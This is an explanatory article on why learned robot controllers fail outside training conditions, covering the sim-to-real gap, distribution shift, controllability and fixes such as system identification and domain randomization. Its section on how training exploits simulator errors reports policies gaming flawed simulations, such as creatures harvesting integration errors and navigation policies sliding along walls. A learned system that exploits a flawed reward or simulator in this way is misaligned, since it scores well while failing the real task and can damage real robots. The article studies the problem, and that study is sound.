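# Why autonomous robots fail outside their training conditions: generalisation, the sim-to-real gap and physical safety

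## What a learned robot controller is, and what it means to control one

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements of its motors. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand. A welding arm in a car plant, for example, repeats a fixed path behind a fence that keeps people out of its reach. A learned controller replaces some or all of the hand-written rules with a function that a computer has fitted to data from recordings of people operating robots or from practice runs in a simulator. Roboticists call this function a policy. It takes in what the robot senses and outputs the next action. Policies can cope with crumpled laundry and unfamiliar kitchens, for which nobody could write a complete set of rules. For the same reason, nobody has a complete description of what a policy will do there, and its mistakes can injure people and break things.

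### One control cycle

The company Physical Intelligence trains robot arms to clear tables, a task it calls "bussing", in which rubbish goes into a bin and dishes go into a tub. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model of the same name in enough detail to follow a single cycle.

The policy is a neural network of about five billion parameters. It receives images from up to four cameras (one at the front, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear), along with a few frames from the preceding seconds. It also receives the arm's pose, measured by sensors in the joints, and a written instruction such as "pick up the plate". It outputs a chunk of 50 future actions, each a target position for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots run at 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of those actions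 before a new chunk, computed from newer images, replaces the rest.

A target position is not yet a motor command. A far simpler program, a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, makes the conversion. In its textbook form it computes for each joint

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed numbers. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second damps the motion. Plates and people appear nowhere in this formula. If the target lies on the far side of a wine glass, the arm pushes towards it, and the further the joint lags behind its target the harder it pushes.

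The plate lifts, the cameras record a changed table, and the next cycle begins.

The timing of the cycle bears on safety. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 to tolerate computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Suppose a person's hand reaches across the table just after the cameras have taken their pictures. With 25 steps per chunk, the next pictures enter the network half a second later, and the actions computed from them may arrive another 0.24 seconds after that. For about three quarters of a second, then, the policy's commands take no account of the hand. (This is arithmetic on the published settings, not a measured reaction time; with 15 steps it comes to a little over half a second.)

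Aljalbout and co-authors at the University of Zurich, NVIDIA and elsewhere give the cycle a general form in a review of robot simulation, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Slightly simplified, it is

$$z_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(z_0, a_0, \dots, z_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, $O$ the sensors, $z_t$ their readings, $\pi$ the policy, $a_t$ the action and $T$ the physics that produces the next state. The action affects the next state, which determines the next image, so a policy helps produce its own future inputs.

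If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected, so a tester can count the errors and take an average. But a robot that knocks over a cup must then act in a situation that its training examples may not have included, and its next action may be worse. This problem is called compounding error. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that it cannot be captured by a fixed set of test examples, the method behind much of the progress in computer vision and language processing. Most robotics problems need an environment that responds to the robot's actions, both for training and for testing.

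### How developers train a policy

In imitation learning, a person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the images and the actions. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the recorded actions probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

$\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings, $o_{t-T:t}$ the recent observations, $a_{t:t+H}$ the chunk of actions that followed them, and $C_t$ the instruction and any other context. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 on an approximation of this objective. The objective measures only resemblance to the recordings, not what happens after the action, so a policy trained this way avoids damaging the wine glass only to the extent that the demonstrators did, and only in situations like theirs.

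A policy can learn a new task from few recordings. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0, a policy that learned four household tasks from 20 teleoperated demonstrations each, or 80 in total. In one task, the robot opens a drawer and puts away the objects on the tabletop. The number of demonstrations somewhat understates the training data required, since the model had already gone through large-scale pretraining on video and actions.

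Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstrator. The policy tries actions, a reward function $R$ scores the results, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error means a great many errors, so developers usually run it in simulation, where a fall costs nothing and one graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with four-legged robots that cross rough ground and with drones that beat human champions at racing. A designer can write harm into $R$, as a penalty for excessive force, say, which the plain imitation objective does not allow. The penalty covers only the harms that the designer thought of and that the simulator reproduces, and no simulator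 matches the world exactly (the reality gap).

Much current work on robot arms combines these methods in a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 89 works, describes how developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot movements. Most of this further training is imitation, and the amount of data is growing. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first such model in 2024; *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000. Reinforcement learning can follow. Kadam and Parsa report that π*0.6, a Physical Intelligence model of November 2025, improved by learning from its own attempts on real robots together with demonstrations and expert corrections. On its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, this more than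 doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

π0.7 is a VLA too, and its developers tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. They report a high rate of success at following instructions there, well above that of their earlier models.

### Distribution shift

Any policy meets situations in use that differ from those in its training data. This is called distribution shift, and it means that the probability of a given observation $o$ differs between training and use, $p_{\text{train}}(o) \neq p_{\text{use}}(o)$. It can happen because the surroundings have changed or because the robot's own actions have taken it somewhere unfamiliar. An observation that was rare or absent in training is called out-of-distribution.

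According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese car-parts maker, could succeed more than 95% of the time under laboratory conditions. The workshop had oil stains on the floor, people walking about and changing light, and engineers had to keep revising the training data to hold the success rate above 98%. At first the robots' hands could not grip the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 training iterations.

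More varied training data makes fewer situations unfamiliar to the robot, but it also makes it harder to tell which ones still are. Ai and colleagues concede that the breadth of their data makes it hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is. This makes it difficult to predict where the robot will be reliable. A good score on a standard test doesn't guarantee reliability either, since Kadam and Parsa cite evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene.

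### Success is not safety

The failures described so far are failures to complete the task. Danger has to be measured separately, because a robot can carry every dish to the tub while swinging a knife past a diner's face, or fail at the task without harming anyone because it never moves.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) define safety as preventing, detecting and mitigating failures that could harm people, damage objects, break a stated constraint or leave the task beyond recovery. The last item goes beyond the usual meaning of safety, since a jammed drawer may end the task without endangering anyone. A narrower definition works better for measurement. A safety constraint is a stated limit, such as a maximum force or no collision, and the violation rate is the share of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in which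 the robot breaks it. Each rollout is scored separately on the task and the constraint, and neither score can be inferred from the other. Kim and colleagues likewise count reliability or robustness as evidence of safety only when a study ties them to a reduction in hazards.

Google DeepMind reports a 98.8% safety rate for its newest robot system on a set of 1,500 prompts, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays an Ars Technica report. Those prompts test whether a user can persuade the robot to do something dangerous, so the rate doesn't measure how hard the gripper squeezes during a harmless task.

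### What it means to control a robot

Controllability here means the ability of developers and operators to predict, bound and stop what a robot does. Prediction means knowing before a rollout how the robot will behave and under which conditions it will fail. Bounding means keeping force, speed or position within limits whatever action the policy outputs. Stopping means halting the robot soon enough and leaving it in a safe state. This can be hard because a two-legged robot falls over without power, and a car that halts in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle.

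Control theory uses the word differently. A system with state $x$ and input $u$, obeying $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, is controllable if some input can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. The standard test is whether the matrix $[B,\, AB,\, \dots,\, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, the number of state variables. This is a property of the machine, regardless of which states anyone wants it to reach. An arm that can reach every pose can also break a window with its gripper, so an operator needs to limit where it goes.

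A written instruction is the obvious way to control a VLA, but the model may not follow it. Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the model will often repeat that action regardless of the instruction. They tested this by reversing the table-clearing task, so that dishes were to go in with the rubbish and rubbish in the dish tub. π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors. But following instructions is itself a learned behaviour, so distribution shift can undo it, while a speed limit in a separate program does not have this weakness because it is not learned.

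Greater autonomy makes all of this harder, partly because tasks get longer. If each step of a job succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten steps of a ten-step job succeed only 82% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that a mistake early in a long task, such as misidentifying an object, can have no visible effect until the robot later touches something. Robots also work in more varied places, where training data covers less of what they meet. Sárosi (2025) reviews 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and finds that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is changing as humanoids leave controlled industrial sites.

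People also watch the robots less. With π0.7, for example, a person can coach the robot through a new job, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, by speaking one instruction per step. The developers then train a second policy on that coaching to give the instructions instead. The job is then fully autonomous, and there is no longer a person at each step who might notice something wrong.

### Where learned robots work in late 2026

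The largest public use of learned controllers is in self-driving taxis, whose software depends heavily on learned components. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and its busiest month there, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October, the company was expanding its service area by nearly 250 square miles within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

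Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage, and they mostly do simple work such as loading, handling and sorting. City News Service reports that Chinese shipments are expected to reach 62,500 in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. At ZhaoFeng, about a dozen robots have produced over 60,000 parts in a year, but they need 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that takes a skilled worker about 15. A 98% success rate over that many parts would still mean about 1,200 failures, and the rate alone wouldn't show what kind of failures they were.

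Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids have assembled car components with a 96% success rate in tests at several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe, UA.News reports. The robots ran on Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. The model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to every command. Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, also said that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular scenarios and a broad range of tasks. If she is right, a general-purpose robot will be less dependable at any given job than a robot specialised for it.

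Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, which plans to put it into two more US warehouses from early 2027, according to ekriti.gr's *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια*. The tote count does not show how much of Digit's control is learned. Some of the largest figures reported for robots are for planned deployments. The British firm Humanoid intends to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032, and TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) gives December 2026 as the start of the first phase, at two German sites.

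Home use is further off, at least for Google. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, which covers the model before version 2.5, did not describe any consumer robot as imminent and noted that the developers had trained the model specifically for every task in its demonstration video.

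## How simulated robots differ from real ones

Developers usually run reinforcement learning in simulation, partly because it takes so many trials. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) estimates that a policy typically needs tens of millions of interactions with its surroundings before it walks stably on two legs. On a physical robot, that would take months of continuous running, wear out the joints and require a person to stand by to pick the robot up. Simulation avoids these problems and also lets developers repeat a trial under identical conditions and measure quantities that the real machine can only estimate, such as the exact force under each foot.

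Simulation has also become very fast. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid walking policies in a quarter of an hour on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. They pushed the simulated robots at random and varied the ground under them, then transferred the policies to two commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The speed matters because developers repeatedly train a policy, try it on the robot and correct the errors they find in the simulator.

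### The reality gap and the performance gap

A simulator replaces the real physics $T_{\text{real}}$ and the real sensors $O_{\text{real}}$ with approximations, $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $O_{\text{sim}}$. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly divide most of the reality gap into a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

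$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To calculate the dynamics gap, one takes a state of the real robot and its action there, compares the next states that the simulator predicts with those that actually follow, and averages the difference over the situations the real robot meets. Errors in simulating ice therefore don't increase the gap if the robot stays indoors. But averaging can hide large errors in rare situations, which is a problem for safety because collisions may be among them.

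Nobody can compute these expectations exactly. A rough substitute is to record a real run, feed the same actions to the simulator, and measure how far the simulated robot strays from the recorded path.

The performance gap concerns one particular policy $\pi$. It is the difference between the total reward that the policy can expect in simulation and in reality:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

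The performance gap is an absolute value, so a policy that does better in reality than in simulation has a gap too. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising this gap, but the real return also has to be high, because a robot that stands still in both worlds has no gap. If a measure of harm replaces the reward, the same formula gives the simulator's error in predicting harm, which theorists can bound in terms of the dynamics gap.

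### When a crude simulator is good enough

A policy can do equally well in two very different worlds if the differences don't affect anything it relies on. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, for example, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to a given point in an unfamiliar building. Some policies trained with full physics, in which the simulator computed the forces on the legs 240 times a second. Others trained without leg physics. Once a second, the simulator moved the robot's body to wherever the commanded velocity would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

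The second simulator has a very large reality gap in its physics, yet its policies reached the goal in all 15 real runs in a furnished office lobby, compared with 93% of runs in simulation. The policies trained with physics succeeded in 40% of their real runs if they came from the Habitat simulator and 67% if they came from iGibson. The iGibson policies had succeeded in only 20% of simulated runs, so they had a performance gap of nearly 50 points in favour of the real robot.

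The crude version worked because the policy only chose a velocity, and Boston Dynamics' own controller moved the legs. Truong and colleagues argue that the other policies had adapted to quirks of a simulated leg controller that the real Spot does not have. Speed was also a factor. In a comparison on another robot, training without physics supplied ten times as much experience in less than half the time, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. The test was also small, with fifteen runs in one lobby.

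The method requires a good existing low-level controller. Truong and colleagues accept that it would not work for dexterous handling of objects or for learning to walk, where the policy has to deal with contact forces itself. Although the policies trained without physics had a perfect success rate, they still brought the robot within 20 cm of an obstacle about three times per run.

### Where simulators go wrong

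Contact is probably the hardest part of the physics to simulate. When a gripper closes on an object, the surfaces deform and may stick, slip or separate, with friction that depends on how fast they slide. Calculating all this in full would be too slow, so simulators usually reduce it to a few contact points, often with imaginary springs and dampers between them. A policy trained this way may grasp a real object and then drop it. Bao and colleagues explain that, for walking robots, badly tuned springs can exaggerate the impact of a footstep or absorb too much of its energy. Soft ground takes a lot of computation to simulate, so training often uses only hard, flat floors, and the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass.

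A simulator checks for collisions using coarse outlines instead of detailed shapes because this is faster. A real robot may therefore hit an edge, or part of its own arm, that the outlines left out.

Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and its joints as free of slack. Real links bend and vibrate under load, and real gears have some slack. The objects a robot handles may also be flexible, and a policy trained on rigid ones can behave unexpectedly when the robot picks up something soft.

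Even correct equations give wrong results if the values for mass or friction are wrong. Movements then typically overshoot or stop short. Two-legged robots are especially sensitive to such errors, according to Bao and colleagues, because their long chains of joints amplify small errors and a wrong mass distribution changes the torques needed to stay upright.

Simulators also introduce errors because they calculate motion in small time steps of length $h$, whereas real motion is continuous. In the simplest scheme, Euler's method, the new position is the old one plus $h$ times the old velocity, and the new velocity is the old one plus $h$ times the acceleration at the old position. For a frictionless pendulum making small swings at angular frequency $\omega$, whose energy should stay constant, each step multiplies the energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$. At 240 steps a second, a pendulum that swings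 back and forth once a second gains about 18% in energy every second. Modern robot simulators generally use schemes that avoid this fault, but all of them trade accuracy for speed, and small errors can accumulate over a long task.

Motors bring in several more discrepancies, most of which follow from one pair of equations that Bao and colleagues give:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - Ri - k_e\omega_m\right), \qquad \tau = k_t\, i$$

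Here $v$ is the voltage, $i$ the current, $R$ and $L$ the resistance and inductance of the windings, $\omega_m$ the motor's speed, $\tau$ its torque, and $k_e$ and $k_t$ constants. Once the current has settled, the torque is $k_t(v - k_e\omega_m)/R$. Many simulators leave out the motor's electrical behaviour and immediately deliver whatever torque the policy commands.

On a real robot, the battery's voltage sags when the motors draw a heavy current, so $v$ drops just when a jumping robot needs the most torque, and the jump falls short. Age and temperature affect the sag, which makes it hard to model. Heat also raises $R$, which weakens the motor further. A fast-moving joint has less torque available than a slow one because $k_e\omega_m$ uses up part of the voltage. The current also takes time to build up because of the inductance $L$. Policies trained without this lag tend to act too aggressively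 or at the wrong moment, and Bao and colleagues report that they become unstable on hardware.

Wear acts more slowly. As joints loosen and parts lose stiffness, a robot's movements may drift or start to vibrate even though its policy hasn't changed.

Further delays arise between the policy and the motor. Manufacturers build filters into their firmware and often don't give users access to them, motor drivers add some hundreds of microseconds, and wireless links lose data. The robot then moves jerkily or freezes. Aljalbout and colleagues write that safety mechanisms also widen the reality gap. Real robots may have virtual walls that the arm must not cross, or an automatic slowdown when the connection drops. Simulations seldom include these mechanisms, so a policy may not have been trained to respond when one activates.

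Simulated sensor data is usually too clean. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, independently of the previous one. Real errors depend on the distance, the lighting and the surface, and they often persist from one reading to the next. A depth camera, for instance, loses data along the edges of objects. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, had a Spot robot search a university floor for everyday objects using software developed in simulation. The simulated depth sensor had a range of 5 metres, but they used the real one only up to 3. Motion blur made the software miss objects as large as wheelie bins. Twice, an operator had to stop the robot from walking into a glass wall it had failed to detect.

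Simulated people are cruder still. They usually follow preset paths with a few simple reactions to the robot, and a policy can learn to depend on those reactions. For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a policy learns not to slow down for them.

### A wet mug

A worked example shows how little it can take. Suppose two fingers hold a mug of mass $m$ = 0.4 kg from either side, each pressing with force $F$. Friction can hold up at most $\mu F$ per finger, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, so the mug stays put only if $2\mu F \ge mg$, that is

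$$F \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

With a friction coefficient of $\mu$ = 0.8 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least about 2.5 N. If the reward includes a penalty for squeezing hard, as it might to protect paper cups, training will push the force down towards that minimum. If the force settles at 3 N, the margin is about 20%.

The real mug is wet and $\mu$ is 0.4, so each finger must press with 4.9 N to hold it. At 3 N per finger, friction supports only 2.4 N of the mug's 3.9 N weight, and the mug falls. This grip would fail at any coefficient of friction below about 0.65. It would also fail with a dry mug if the robot lifted it with an upward acceleration of more than about 2.2 m/s².

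In a simulation with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a robot that grips with 3 N and lifts gently succeeds every time, so its success rate would not show that real mugs may slip. Gripping with 20 N would hold the mugs but crush paper cups.

### How training exploits the errors

Training favours behaviour that scores well in simulation, including behaviour that scores well because of errors in the simulator. A policy therefore tends to do worse on a real robot than its simulated score predicts. If the errors only added random disturbance, it would do better than predicted about as often as worse.

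Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, make the argument precise. Let $\xi$ stand for the physical quantities that the developer doesn't know exactly, such as masses, friction and delays. Training uses $n$ simulated worlds with values $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ drawn from a plausible range, and picks the policy parameters $\theta$ with the best average score $\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\theta, \xi_i)$. Then

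$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

Muratore and colleagues call the left-hand side the simulation optimization bias. The proof starts from the fact that the best sample score is at least as high as any given policy's sample score, which on average equals that policy's true score. So the best sample score is on average at least as high as the true score of every policy, including the best one.

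When a developer picks the policy that scores highest in simulation, that score tends to overestimate the policy's real performance. Suppose two policies are both truly worth 10 points, and a simulator independently scores each one 1 point too high or too low with equal probability. If the developer keeps the one with the higher score, that score averages 10.5, because at least one of the two errors is positive in three cases out of four. The overestimate grows as the developer compares more policies. With ten such policies, the highest score averages almost 11, though each policy is worth only 10.

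The bias shrinks as $n$ grows, which is one argument for domain randomization (training in many randomly varied worlds). But the theorem assumes that the real world comes from the same range as the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover faults that all the simulated worlds share. Sampling more worlds won't remove those faults.

Faults in simulated physics are an old problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution, includes the virtual swimming creatures of the computer-graphics artist Karl Sims. His simulator used Euler's method, and some of the creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The resulting integration errors gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that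 exploits modelling errors can damage a real robot.

### The robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether researchers could use Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, to distinguish good navigation policies from bad ones. The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a camera, which had to reach given coordinates by moving forward 25 cm or turning 30 degrees at a time.

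Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies in simulation for 500 million steps each. They set out cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement in 3D, and ran the same routes in the real room and in its simulated copy. Half of the 810 runs were in the real room and took 40.5 hours, while the simulated half took less than a minute.

The first tests used essentially the settings of a 2019 competition that was judged entirely in simulation. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in the simulated room, but on the real robot their success rates varied widely. The main cause was the way the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into an obstacle, Habitat slid it along the surface instead of stopping it, as many simulators and game engines do to give people smoother control. The policies had learned to steer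 into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot's bump sensors force it to stop on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even where that line cut through a wall, so a slide could make the route look shorter than the shortest possible one.

To measure how well simulation predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the policies' simulated scores $s_i$ and real scores $r_i$, which they call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC:

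$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}$$

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, which makes the simulated result nearly useless as a guide. For SPL, a score from 0 to 1 that also rewards short paths, it was 0.603. The researchers then varied the settings for sliding and for random error in the robot's movements. With both turned off, the correlations rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of policy pairs that simulation ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five out of 36. One camera-only policy's score in the simulated room fell from 0.80 to 0.64 with sliding off, close to its real score of 0.61.

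Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest correlation on the same nine policies and the same real runs, so 0.844 measures how well those settings fit the existing data and has not been checked on new policies. With only nine policies, the correlation is also uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. Zero movement error gave the best predictions even though real robots move imprecisely, and Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong.

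The fix improved Habitat as a test, but it is less clear whether it improved Habitat for training. The three policies trained with sliding on had real-world SPL scores between 0.58 and 0.64, while the six trained with it off ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. The two groups also differed in how much movement error they were trained with.

More recent comparisons are encouraging for some tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which presents a large collection of simulated environments, reports a correlation of 0.96 between policies' scores at picking up objects in simulation and their results in 752 real attempts. For opening and closing things, the correlation is positive but less certain because there were fewer real trials. However, a high correlation doesn't rule out a large performance gap. If every policy scored 30 points lower in the real world than in simulation, the correlation would still be 1.

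In the university search, Chua and colleagues measured a success rate of 45.5% over 66 real trials, compared with a reported 53.9% in simulation. With so few real trials, the difference could be due to chance, or to the simulated tests using different buildings and fewer kinds of object. In 14 of the 36 failed real trials the robot ran out of time, and in two it walked towards the glass.

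## Training methods that narrow the gap between simulation and reality

The wet mug fell because the simulator used a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the real coefficient was 0.4. A developer could measure the real friction and correct the simulator, or train the policy on a range of friction values. The policy could also learn to estimate friction from sensor readings as the robot grips. Developers can add recordings from the real robot to the simulated training data, and a person can correct the robot's mistakes after transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend making the simulator as accurate as possible first, then training the policy to cope with the remaining errors.

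### Measuring the real robot

System identification means adjusting a simulator's parameters $p$ until its predictions match recordings of the real machine. If $q_i^{\text{real}}$ are the recorded joint angles and $q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)$ the simulated ones under the same commands, the developer looks for

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\right\|^2$$

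*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) presents PACE, a recent method for fitting a simulation to a real legged robot. The researchers hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth at a steadily rising frequency, typically for 20 to 40 seconds. They then send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters. An evolutionary search keeps the values that best reproduce the recorded motion, varies them and tries again, which takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card. The search fits four values for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and a constant angle error) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 values for a robot with 12 joints.

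Adding more parameters can make the result worse, because different values may produce the same motion. Without friction, a joint under a PD controller obeys roughly

$$I\ddot q + d\,\dot q = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $I$ is the inertia and $d$ the damping. Doubling $I$, $d$, $K_p$ and $K_d$ together leaves the motion unchanged, so no recording of the motion can reveal their absolute size. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore treat $K_p$ and $K_d$ as known. Aljalbout and colleagues give a similar example with a block that a robot pushes across a table. The resistance is $\mu m g$, so a heavy, slippery block can feel the same as a light, rough one. A simulator with the wrong mass and the wrong friction could predict the push correctly and then get the lift wrong.

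Bjelonic and colleagues tested PACE on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing 53 kg. They trained three policies with the same rewards and commanded each to walk forward at 1 m/s. The first, trained in a simulator with no fitted motor model, lost control within about three seconds, and a crane caught the robot. The PACE policy walked at about 0.85 m/s, and so did the third policy, whose simulator used an actuator network (a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a motor responds to commands). They don't report how many times they repeated the walk, so the test distinguishes the two policies that walked from the one that lost control, but can't show which of the two successful methods is better.

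Hwangbo and others introduced actuator networks in 2019, also on ANYmal. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the resulting policies could walk and get up after a fall without any training on the real robot, but the idea has been slow to spread beyond four-legged machines. An actuator network can reproduce effects that nobody has written an equation for, but it needs more data. The 2019 version used about four minutes of recordings with torque measurements, while PACE needed about 20 seconds of joint angles.

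A developer can also keep the simulator and learn only a correction to it, called a residual model. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes such an experiment on a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, with one of its joints modified. The researchers learned a correction for that joint's motor alone, then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. The policy then performed better on the physical robot.

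Fitting a simulator's parameters does not help with effects it leaves out. One ANYmal policy ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the real battery could not supply more than 32 amperes and the fitted model had no such limit. The fitted values also go out of date as the robot warms up and wears.

System identification is best suited to things that stay the same, especially the robot's own body. A robot could measure the friction of one wet mug and calculate that it needs 4.9 N per finger to grip it, but the next mug may be greasy and need a different force.

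### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomization does not need the exact value. The developer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, and the simulator draws new values $\xi$ from these ranges as training proceeds. Training then looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the highest average return:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta, \xi)\right]$$

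Tobin and others popularised the method for vision in 2017, by varying the appearance of simulated scenes, and Peng and others did the same for physics in 2018. The best-known result is OpenAI's robot hand of 2019, which manipulated a Rubik's cube. Its developers automated the choice of ranges, so that training widened a range whenever the policy did well enough within it. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that, in ten trials, the real hand solved cubes needing 15 face rotations six times and the hardest cubes, which need 26, only twice.

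Training over wide ranges can make a policy use more force than an object needs. Suppose the mug's friction coefficient can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Holding the mug takes about 6.5 N per finger at 0.3 and 2.5 N at 0.8. A policy that cannot distinguish one mug from another must use 6.5 N on all of them to avoid ever dropping one. If it also cannot distinguish a mug from a paper cup, it will use 6.5 N on the cup and may crush it.

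Maximising the average return doesn't even rule out dropped mugs. Say the reward is 8 points for holding the mug, minus 1 point per newton of force, and every friction value in the range is equally likely. A force of $F$ newtons holds the mug if $\mu \ge 1.96/F$, so for forces between 2.5 and 6.5 N the average return is

$$J(F) = 8 \cdot \frac{0.8 - 1.96/F}{0.5} - F$$

This is highest at a grip force of about 5.6 N. The best policy by this standard drops every mug with a friction coefficient below 0.35, which is one mug in ten. An objective that gave more weight to the worst cases would produce a firmer grip.

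Randomization also cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. If the simulator treats every object as rigid, a simulated paper cup will never buckle, whatever its mass and friction, so the policy cannot learn that cups can be crushed. Similarly, randomizing joint friction over any range would not have taught the running ANYmal's policy about the robot's battery.

Practitioners know the loss of precision well. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may move cautiously even on a robot that matches the simulator's standard settings, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing good parameter ranges takes considerable human effort. The same trade-off applies to vision. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025)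 cites experiments in which some variation in camera position helped transfer and too much hindered it.

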